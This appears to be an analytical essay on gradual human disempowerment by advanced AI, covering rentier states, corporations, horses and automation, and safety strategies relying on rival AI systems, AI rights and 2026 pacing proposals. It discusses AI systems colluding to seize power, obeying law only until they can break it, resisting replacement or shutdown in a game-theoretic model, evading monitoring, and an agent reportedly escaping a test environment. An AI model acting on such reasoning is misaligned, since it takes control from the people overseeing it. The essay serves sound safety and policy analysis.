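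Qatar and the United Arab Emirates cast doubt on the idea that states look after the people whose work they need. Foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population in both countries and do most of the work, but the governments reserve the most generous benefits for citizens. These workers are easy to replace and can lose their right to stay. Citizens live well without being economically necessary, although they can't vote their rulers out. The citizens' position resembles the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

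Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per head after it found oil, but most of its people stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil in 1969, and it saved much of the money in a public fund. Norway's example suggests that democracies could keep control of AI income if they set up strong institutions before it arrives. Those institutions could still fail, as they did in Venezuela, which had been a democracy for four decades before an oil-funded government dismantled its checks on power.

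None of these countries shows what would happen if a state could also do without human soldiers. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia promised its citizens about $130 billion in new spending, probably in part because it feared unrest. Bahrain put down its protests with the help of troops and police from neighbouring countries. An automated security force could give every government that kind of outside help, and less reason to spend money on preventing unrest.

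### What formal power is worth

Those in office would still have the legal power to change course. Legislators could repeal a law, ministers could cancel a contract, and voters could replace them.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that politicians may come to depend on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this dependence could become permanent. In this scenario, institutions skip human deliberation because it is slow, and the people who could have challenged the AI's recommendations leave or lose their skills. Elections continue, but elected politicians mostly approve recommendations they cannot judge.

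In Sahoo's simulations, human institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. The model is abstract, so these numbers are not a forecast. The underlying worry is reasonable, but it applies less to results that officials can see without understanding the AI system, such as a town running out of water.

Formal power also protects officeholders more reliably than it protects citizens, who could lose all influence if the AI systems obeyed only the president. Citizens would be safer if elections still decided who gave the systems orders and no official could change those orders alone.

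Sahoo proposes protected budgets for institutions that deal with long-term risks, and a requirement that people deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI would be faster. A government that did this alone might lose some firms to countries with quicker approvals. It could accept this loss if its market was large enough that the firms still had to follow its rules.

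## Whether competing corporations are a precedent

Governments have centuries of experience with organisations more capable than any one person. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and outlive everyone who works for it. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, Kuipers (2012) calls corporations intelligent agents because they make plans and use resources to pursue their own goals. Even the most powerful people in a large company may not control it. Apple, for example, forced out its founder Steve Jobs in 1985.

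Corporations are superhuman only at some things. A company can design a rocket that no engineer could design alone, but it can't play chess much better than its best player. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* therefore counts them as superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense.

Corporations compete with one another and have no common plan against humanity, and most people have become much richer while they have done so. Anyone who expects competition among AI agents to disempower people has to explain why competition among corporations has not.

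### The case for optimism

A bakery chain can feed its customers well without caring about them. It will lose sales if it doesn't offer better bread than its rivals, and staff if it doesn't offer decent jobs. If it raised a private army to seize other bakeries, the police would stop it, and competitors that had bought ovens instead would take its customers. When the law prohibits theft and violence, competition makes serving people the easiest way to get rich. Optimists infer that the same rules could make AI agents useful to people, even if the agents don't care about them.

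People have fared well while corporations competed. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) reports that real wages and the number of jobs have risen fairly steadily across the industrialised world since the mid-nineteenth century. Corporations deserve only part of the credit, since science, public schools and trade unions also helped.

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace uses corporations as a precedent against a common argument for AI risk. The argument is that superhuman systems with goals will probably have bad ones, and will gather power until they control the future. Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" and finds that most of the steps still seem to apply. Few people think corporations will end humanity, so she concludes that the argument proves too much. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who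 can restrain them. Grace answers that the argument about AI then needs to include this difference. Kulveit and colleagues do include it, because their version starts from institutions' need for people.

Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* applies this precedent to superhuman machines. It calls corporations sociopaths that have also been a great force for good, and predicts that their boards will hand more and more decisions to computers. The first superhuman machines would be expensive to run, so they would have to earn money by selling things people want. The essay says this motive would last "at least for a while". That qualification matters because machines could later earn money from each other.

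In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in two settings, a consultancy and a software company. The teams achieved more of their business goals but followed the ethical standards set for them less closely. Agents working on one small part of a task overlooked the ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. Some optimists think that a firm can behave better than the agents inside it. These results count against the idea that organisation alone improves behaviour, but they don't show how the same teams would behave under competition and law.

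### Companies that ruled, polluted and grew rich

The East India Company is the standard example of what a corporation can do where law is weak. In 1765 it won the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it kept collecting them through the famine of 1769–70. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the company, reported in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, although some historians think the toll was much lower. He also reported that the company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

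The company had French and Dutch rivals, but it is not a pure case of competition because it had a monopoly on British trade with Asia. It also depended on Indians to farm the land, pay the taxes and fill most of its army. This dependence did not protect them from the famine, but it gave them some power over the company. A rebellion that began among its Indian soldiers in 1857 led the British government to take over from it the next year, though this left Indians under foreign rule.

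*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies to Grace that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any corporation, so governments are the better comparison. Governments have a much worse record than corporations, having killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, including many of their own citizens whose work they needed.

Fossil-fuel companies did harm under much stronger laws. They sold cheap energy that made billions of people richer, but the pollution fell largely on outsiders. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) found that most of the warming projections Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 were accurate, while the company publicly cast doubt on the science. Oil companies that competed for customers also worked together in the Global Climate Coalition, founded in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. The alliance did not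 last, as BP and Shell left in the late 1990s, but it shows that competing companies can cooperate politically.

Korinek suggests that large technology companies may be "harbingers" of AI agents that own things. These companies spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves and accumulate growing wealth, while their shareholders have very limited control. He is right about most shareholders, but a single shareholder can still control a company. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta although he owns less than a fifth of its shares. The other shareholders have little control, but they can still sell their shares and spend the money. These companies are better evidence that a few people could hold most of the power than that machines could.

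Leggett, in *Feeding the Beast* (2021), argues that the corporate form itself endangers people. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so most care only about the return. Managers have to put shareholders first, so employees who push for other priorities risk losing their jobs. Competition then directs capital to the companies that most ruthlessly ignore everything except the return. Leggett concludes that human life and welfare count in this system only where the return depends on them.

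This overstates how single-minded companies have to be. Kuipers points out that American law lets directors consider employees, customers and the community if they can justify it by the company's long-term interests. But Leggett's exception matters because returns have depended on people for as long as corporations have existed, which could explain much of the optimists' evidence. If AI agents did the work, the corporate form would give managers a reason to remove people wherever machines were cheaper.

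### Which protections would survive automation

The table compares today's corporations with firms in which AI agents do all the work.

| Feature of corporations | How it protects people now | Would it survive automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | Firms have to pay them | No |
| Strikes | Workers can stop production | No, unless a vital human job remains |
| Human customers | Firms have to make what people want | Only if people have other income |
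| Human owners | People can spend the profits | Yes, if law holds and AI agents are aligned |
| Human managers | They can refuse orders or go to prison | Only if law requires them |
| Slow decisions | Others have time to respond | Mostly not |
| Difficulty of copying | Harmful firms spread slowly | Not for software, partly for factories |
| Exposure to law | Courts can fine or dissolve firms | Yes, if courts can find who is responsible |

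Strikes work when employers can't easily replace the strikers. In 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers walked out. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them and kept planes flying with supervisors and military controllers. AI agents could replace strikers in almost any occupation. Kulveit and colleagues add that harmful industries, which some people now refuse to work for, could easily hire capable AI workers.

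Companies could still need customers after they no longer need workers, but that would protect only people with income from something other than a job. Kulveit and his co-authors put consumer spending at about 70 percent of US output and pay for labour at about 60 percent, so most of customers' money now comes from work.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) rejects the comparison between corporations and AI mainly because corporations have human owners and managers. A court can trace a corporation's decisions to people, and some of them can go to prison. Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, got a seven-year sentence in the United States in 2017 for his part in hiding diesel emissions. *How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware law still requires a corporation's directors to be human. That requirement leaves someone to blame, but a director who can't follow what the AI agents are doing can't do much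 to restrain them.

Developers could restore some of this protection by building agents that refuse to do anything that would be illegal for a person. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes this as one of two main proposals for applying human law to AI. Such agents might be more reliable than employees who fear for their jobs. But the paper warns that billions of agents could obey the law and still do damage together, through small, rapid decisions that are individually harmless.

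Companies also spread slowly because people are hard to copy. A restaurant chain has to find and train a manager for every new branch. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that firms staffed entirely by AI could copy and merge their workers and managers, and would therefore grow and improve at unprecedented speed. A restaurant chain would still have to build its restaurants, so this change would come first in businesses that sell software or advice. Copying could also help inspectors, who could learn something about all of an agent's copies by testing one.

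Law is probably the protection most worth preserving, but it depends on finding whoever caused the harm. *How to Count AIs* imagines a person who asks an AI assistant to speed up their internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and one of them routes traffic through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the agent that approved the route.

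The proposed solution is an "A-corp", a company run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people. Each of its official actions would need a digital certificate, so a court could trace the action to the company and its owners. The company would also hold the money and computing power its agents need, so a fine would make their goals harder to achieve. This design would preserve much of what makes corporate law effective. But *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that people already hide behind companies to commit fraud, and that giving AI systems a similar legal shield would make this worse.

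### What happened to horses

Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, used farm horses to illustrate how machines can replace labour. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, and then fell to about three million by 1960. Each farmer independently bought a tractor when it was worth the money, much as each parcel firm switches to AI agents.

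Horses had done well despite earlier technologies. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that a railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to one in 1833. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because people and goods still had to get to and from the stations. Someone in 1900 could have used this record to dismiss the threat from engines. The long record of human gains alongside corporations may mislead in the same way, because it comes from a time when no machine could do most human work. A paper from the Hoover Institution also uses the history of horses to argue that people could benefit from AI at first and become obsolete later.

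Farmers replaced horses with tractors even though horses had a comparative advantage in some work. In the essay's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles (one ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer with both and three acres to plough should give one acre to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another ten ton-miles. If hauling pays 10 cents per ton-mile, the horse adds $1 a day. If the horse costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer does better without it. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

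Unlike horses, whose owners decided how many to breed, people decide for themselves whether to have children. Leontief also pointed out that people can reason and vote, and he hoped they would vote for shorter working hours and income support. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own capital and revolt.

Leontief's forecast of rising unemployment was wrong. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that American unemployment was above 10 percent when he made his case again in September 1982, and that it later fell to 5.5 percent or lower several times. His mistake is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about when computers will become a general substitute for people. It doesn't refute the analogy, because they had not yet become one.

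Leontief gave a more hopeful example of an Iowa farm family that owned its machines. The family worked far fewer hours than it had fifty years earlier and earned perhaps no more in wages, but lived much better on the return from its equipment. Conversable Economist points out that about 90 percent of the neighbours left farming over the same period. Many of them found other work, but that would be much harder if machines could do every job. Ownership would not protect most people either, since Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 percent of the wealth. Those people would have to rely on votes or revolt, and both could become less effective if a government no longer needed human workers or soldiers.

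### When companies want the land but not the people

Some companies have wanted a place's resources much more than its inhabitants' labour. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands, now part of Indonesia, to control the trade in nutmeg. Its rivalry with English traders did not stop its forces from killing, enslaving or driving out most of the islanders. The company brought in slaves to work the plantations.

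Oil companies likewise need Alaska's oil much more than they need most Alaskans to work for them. But Alaskans could vote, and in 1976 they voted two to one for a state fund to save part of the oil revenue. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that it paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Rival companies were present in both places, so the Alaskans owed their protection to political power and a state that enforced their rights.

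The history of corporations is good evidence that people can prosper alongside competing, self-interested organisations when law is strong and the economy needs them, but weak evidence about what happens when the economy stops needing them. Alaska's oil fund pays residents a dividend, but it does so in a country whose courts, army and businesses still depend on human work.

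## Safety strategies that count on AI systems being divided

Some writers expect AI systems with different goals to help keep people's rights in force, because the systems would need protection from each other. Such rights, enforced by a government, are why Alaskans get a share of their state's oil money. Others hope that rival systems will expose each other's plots, or that people can give the systems separate jobs and little chance to conspire.

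Two questions apply to each of these strategies: whether it makes AI systems less likely to seize power together, and whether it slows uncoordinated displacement, in which people lose work, resources or influence to systems that compete separately. A strategy that prevents AI systems from ever seizing power together could still leave the parcel workers without jobs.

### Rivals that watch one another

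In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) complains that experts picture advanced AI only as a corporation's slave, an ever-expanding blob, or a single all-powerful system like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He thinks all three lead to disaster, and proposes instead a population of separate AI individuals, each accountable for its actions.

In his WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, Brin describes how this might work. Each AI would have a "Soul Kernel" in a known physical place, even if it did most of its work elsewhere. Others could check the kernel, much as a police officer checks a driving licence. AI systems would watch one another for schemes and have reasons to report them, which Brin prefers to a central agency or slow human courts. In *Ah, the Unabomber*, he dismisses programmed-in ethics and hopes that ethics might emerge if people keep AI systems "skeptically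 competitive with each other".

Brin (2026) suggests that powerful AI systems might choose this arrangement themselves, because they could see an apparently empty universe and conclude that other civilisations stagnated under concentrated power. This is very speculative. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* traces the hope for diverse, mutually accountable machines to a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. It also reports Michael Anissimov's objection that Brin was treating AI systems too much like people.

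Having rival AI systems report on each other would, if it worked, make a secret plot harder. It would do little to stop AI systems from displacing people, because a rival has something to report only when another system breaks a rule. A robotaxi company might expose a competitor's unsafe cars, but it would have nothing to report if those cars were safe, legal and cheaper than human drivers.

Adding rivals can even speed up displacement. Suppose a plot can succeed only if every AI system that knows about it stays silent, and each system independently has a 10 percent chance of exposing it. Now suppose the owners of several parcel firms would like to keep their human staff, but each independently has a 10 percent chance of giving in within a year. Once one firm switches to AI agents, the rest have to follow. The probabilities work the same way in both cases, so adding firms makes a switch more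 likely just as adding AI systems makes exposure more likely.

| Number of systems or firms | Chance that none breaks ranks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

Going from 2 to 20 makes the plot much more likely to fail and, for the same reason, the owners' restraint more likely to fail. The number of rivals matters less if owners care only about profit, since even a monopolist would save $2 a parcel by switching.

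The systems also have to be independent. Twenty copies of one model might all join a plot or all refuse, so they would offer little more protection than a single copy. An economy in which hundreds of firms use the same model could therefore have fierce competition but very little protection from a plot.

### Specialised systems that need not collude

The engineer Eric Drexler's approach relies less on rivalry. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a bounded task, instead of one agent with its own goals. Some systems could produce designs or plans while others looked for faults in them. Drexler later argued that such systems need not collude, even if they are superhuman at their tasks.

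Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, answered that twenty systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they could all gain from it. Drexler replied that a system can be superhuman at solving problems without being a mind with its own goals. He thought dismissing such a promising approach would require something like a theorem.

Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what would stop the stronger systems that someone would build six months later. Drexler proposed first using the weaker systems to build strong defences, so that later systems could achieve little, whatever they planned. One reader doubted that careful developers could do this before less careful ones built a general agent. This objection is premise 2 applied to AI research, and Drexler's strategy seems most vulnerable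 to it.

Drexler's approach could lower the risk of a joint seizure of power, but it would not save many jobs. A company can automate a warehouse with a hundred narrow services as easily as with one general agent. People's share of wealth would be safer, though, because a service with no goals of its own has no reason to save money or buy land, and the income would go to whoever owned the service.

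### Laws that AI systems also need

Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether machines share their values and more about whether machines obey the law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares people living among far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have little labour to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If the machines kept peace among themselves using the same law that protected people's property, people could live comfortably on their investments, though they would no longer be at the centre of events.

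Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, has made a similar case in online debates. He argues that trying to take over the world is risky, and that AI systems could get rich more easily by selling their labour. He compares AI systems robbing people to a billionaire robbing a minimum-wage worker. He also argues that AI systems would have reason to avoid weakening property rights, because newer models will make each generation of AI obsolete, and a system that helped confiscate the wealth of obsolete humans might later lose its own in the same way.

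Barnett's critics answered that AI systems might obey the law only until they could safely break it. One critic also argued that AI systems might come to value the raw materials in a city far more than anything its inhabitants could sell them. Barnett did not claim that peace was certain, and said a large war among AI systems would worry him a great deal.

The law could also protect AI systems from one another without protecting people. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court refused to recognise land titles that private buyers had obtained directly from Native nations. It held that those nations could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. American settlers had much stronger property rights among themselves. Barnett's point about obsolescence gives AI systems a reason to protect older AI systems, but they could exclude people from those protections without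 risking their own once they become obsolete.

If Barnett is right, AI systems will probably not seize power together, but people's share of wealth will still shrink. He expects AI systems to leave people alone partly because they can lawfully become far richer than people. He asked his critics whether they would call it a catastrophe if AI systems owned 99.99 percent of the universe and people were still many times richer than today. If the economy grew a million-fold, people's 0.01 percent would be worth a hundred times today's whole economy. One critic, who cared mostly about what happens to the rest of the universe, thought losing so much of it would be about as bad as a violent takeover.

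### Rights that make trade pay better than war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) begin by predicting conflict between people and AI systems under present law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. If a system shares 40 percent of its developer's goals, for example, the developer will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The system then has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down.

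They model this as a game in which each side can attack or hold back. The table gives people's payoff first and the AI system's second.

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People hold back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

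Salib and Goldstein reject simpler remedies. Threatening punishment would do little to deter an AI system that already expects to be shut down. AI systems would find a right not to be shut down hard to believe, because people could withdraw it as AI became more capable. The two sides could not rely on a peace contract, because a successful attack would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. People and AI systems could then make billions of small bargains, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure. With the payoffs above, peace becomes stable if trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Trade therefore helps only if each side trusts the other enough to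 begin.

Trade prevents attacks only if both sides gain enough from it. If trade added 2,500 for people but only 1,000 for the AI system, the system would still prefer to attack, and people who expected this would attack too. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have something useful to sell for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. But an AI system could also trade with other AI systems. If those systems could supply nearly everything people did, it would lose little by attacking people, so having many AI systems could weaken the protection that trade gives people.

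The rights could also speed up the decline in people's share of wealth, because AI systems could keep what they earned and use it to buy land. But *Beyond Control*, an essay in favour of AI rights, points out that an AI system with property has something to lose, so fines can deter it. A government could also tax that property. Salib and Goldstein do not present the rights as a complete solution, and their main aim is to prevent a catastrophic war.

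### How much of a failure this is

These strategies are meant to prevent a seizure of power, so it would be unfair to call them failures because they do not stop displacement. Preventing a seizure also keeps other remedies available. For example, a government must remain in power to tax AI firms.

Secure property rights also protect people's absolute wealth, even when their share of the total shrinks. In the earlier example of unequal growth, people end up with only 1 percent of all wealth but 130 times as much as they started with. Hanson's retirees would be in that position, and many people would happily accept it. The protection is much weaker for people who own little or have to buy land, and it does not guarantee control.

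The criticism applies most to Brin, who presents rivalry as a general way to tame the powerful. The strategies' side effects are a more serious problem, because more rivals can make restraint harder, and property rights can help AI systems accumulate wealth that no human can spend. Anyone who adopts these strategies therefore needs a separate plan for dealing with human displacement.

### Agreements that could help or harm people

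Competitors usually need an agreement to end a race that hurts them all. If AI agents could make promises and verify that others kept them, they might stop wasting resources on competition. They could use the same ability to fix prices or to divide territory, as three programs do in one of Critch's stories. Preventing them from communicating would make both kinds of agreement harder.

Human law separates acceptable agreements from unacceptable ones partly by looking at what they do. Courts enforce most contracts but not price-fixing deals. People could similarly allow AI agents to make agreements that are public, limited to a stated purpose and cancellable by a human authority. This would not catch secret deals or tacit coordination, which involves no agreement to inspect.

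A government can avoid some of the difficulty by setting the limit itself, because a tax or a binding rule restrains every firm in a market without requiring their AI agents to trust each other. Governments that compete to host those firms may then need an agreement among themselves, but people would make that agreement.

AI developers have already run into the same problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a US antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Later that month, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. They based the complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).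 The alleged victims are paying subscribers (AP, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

A slowdown pact would count as a coalition, because each company would hold back only if the others did. Whether it helped or harmed outsiders would depend on its terms. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies sought a broad exemption from antitrust liability, and the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. One position in a debate in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is that existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel. If so, a narrow pact would not need an exemption.

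### The limits that OpenAI proposed

Altman described three ways to govern superintelligence to his staff in October, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) summarises them as an international inspectorate, a merger of the main laboratories, and a single company strong enough to stop all the others. Altman preferred the inspectorate and rejected the single company. He also said OpenAI could not give up its competitive advantage while waiting for everyone to agree. A merger would end much of the race but leave fewer independent AI systems to check one another.

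In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also want laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

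They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. The formula is

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI says it lost ground when it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment. But OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that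 the proposal amounts to having no limits.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He objected that perplexity covers only a model's initial training on text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems through trial and reward. In his example, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored lower on a measure of overall capability (137 against 149), so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first.

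Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their scores look worse without weakening their models. A limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly argues that monitoring and AI's role in building new models deserve at least as much attention as performance.

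In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best such models. If this holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds, because companies under a cap would put more effort into other methods.

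Halving the speed would still give people more time to improve monitoring and prepare for displacement. But these limits apply to systems more capable than people, and parcel firms can replace their staff with much weaker systems.

### Taxes, liability and representation

Other remedies act on the whole economy, whichever AI systems are in it. The table compares them with limits on developers.

| Remedy | Effect on a joint seizure of power | Effect on displacement |
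|---|---|---|
| Limits on developers | Gives people time to improve monitoring | Delays it, if the main rivals comply |
| Taxes and broad ownership | Little | Replaces lost income and supports the human share |
| Liability | Gives developers a reason to take care | Little, because fair competition is lawful |
| Human representatives with AI help | Helps people notice and respond | Helps people keep control, if the AI is aligned |

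Taxes and broad ownership most help people who lose their wages. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund to give every US citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI calls for New Deal scale policy overhaul*, AI companies would provide some of the initial money. The fund would invest in AI developers and in firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens.

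If such a fund held a fifth of every AI-run firm, including each new one, people's share of total wealth could not fall below about 20 percent. In the earlier example, the amount of land a typical fortune could buy would stop falling at about a fifth of its original level, instead of a hundredth. But a fund for US citizens would do nothing for workers elsewhere, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could stop the payments.

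Liability works better against accidents and pollution than against lost work. In 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees by half or more. The court ruled that they had no claim, and the law still generally doesn't compensate people for losses from fair competition. A parcel worker could sue over an injury from a delivery robot, but not over losing a job to one.

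Amodei wants new AI rules to leave existing liability in place, but does not think liability is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because liability alone does not give companies the right incentives. One reason is that a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

Giving people AI representatives addresses control more directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could argue for people's interests and keep up with fast competition. A town council might use one to review a data centre's water contract overnight and leave the vote to the councillors. People could also use delegates to direct rewards to AI systems that serve them, or to bargain over harms.

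The delegates would need to be well aligned, and the councillors would need the power to reject the contract. Diversity among AI systems would also help here, because a council with two independent advisers could at least see where the advisers disagreed.
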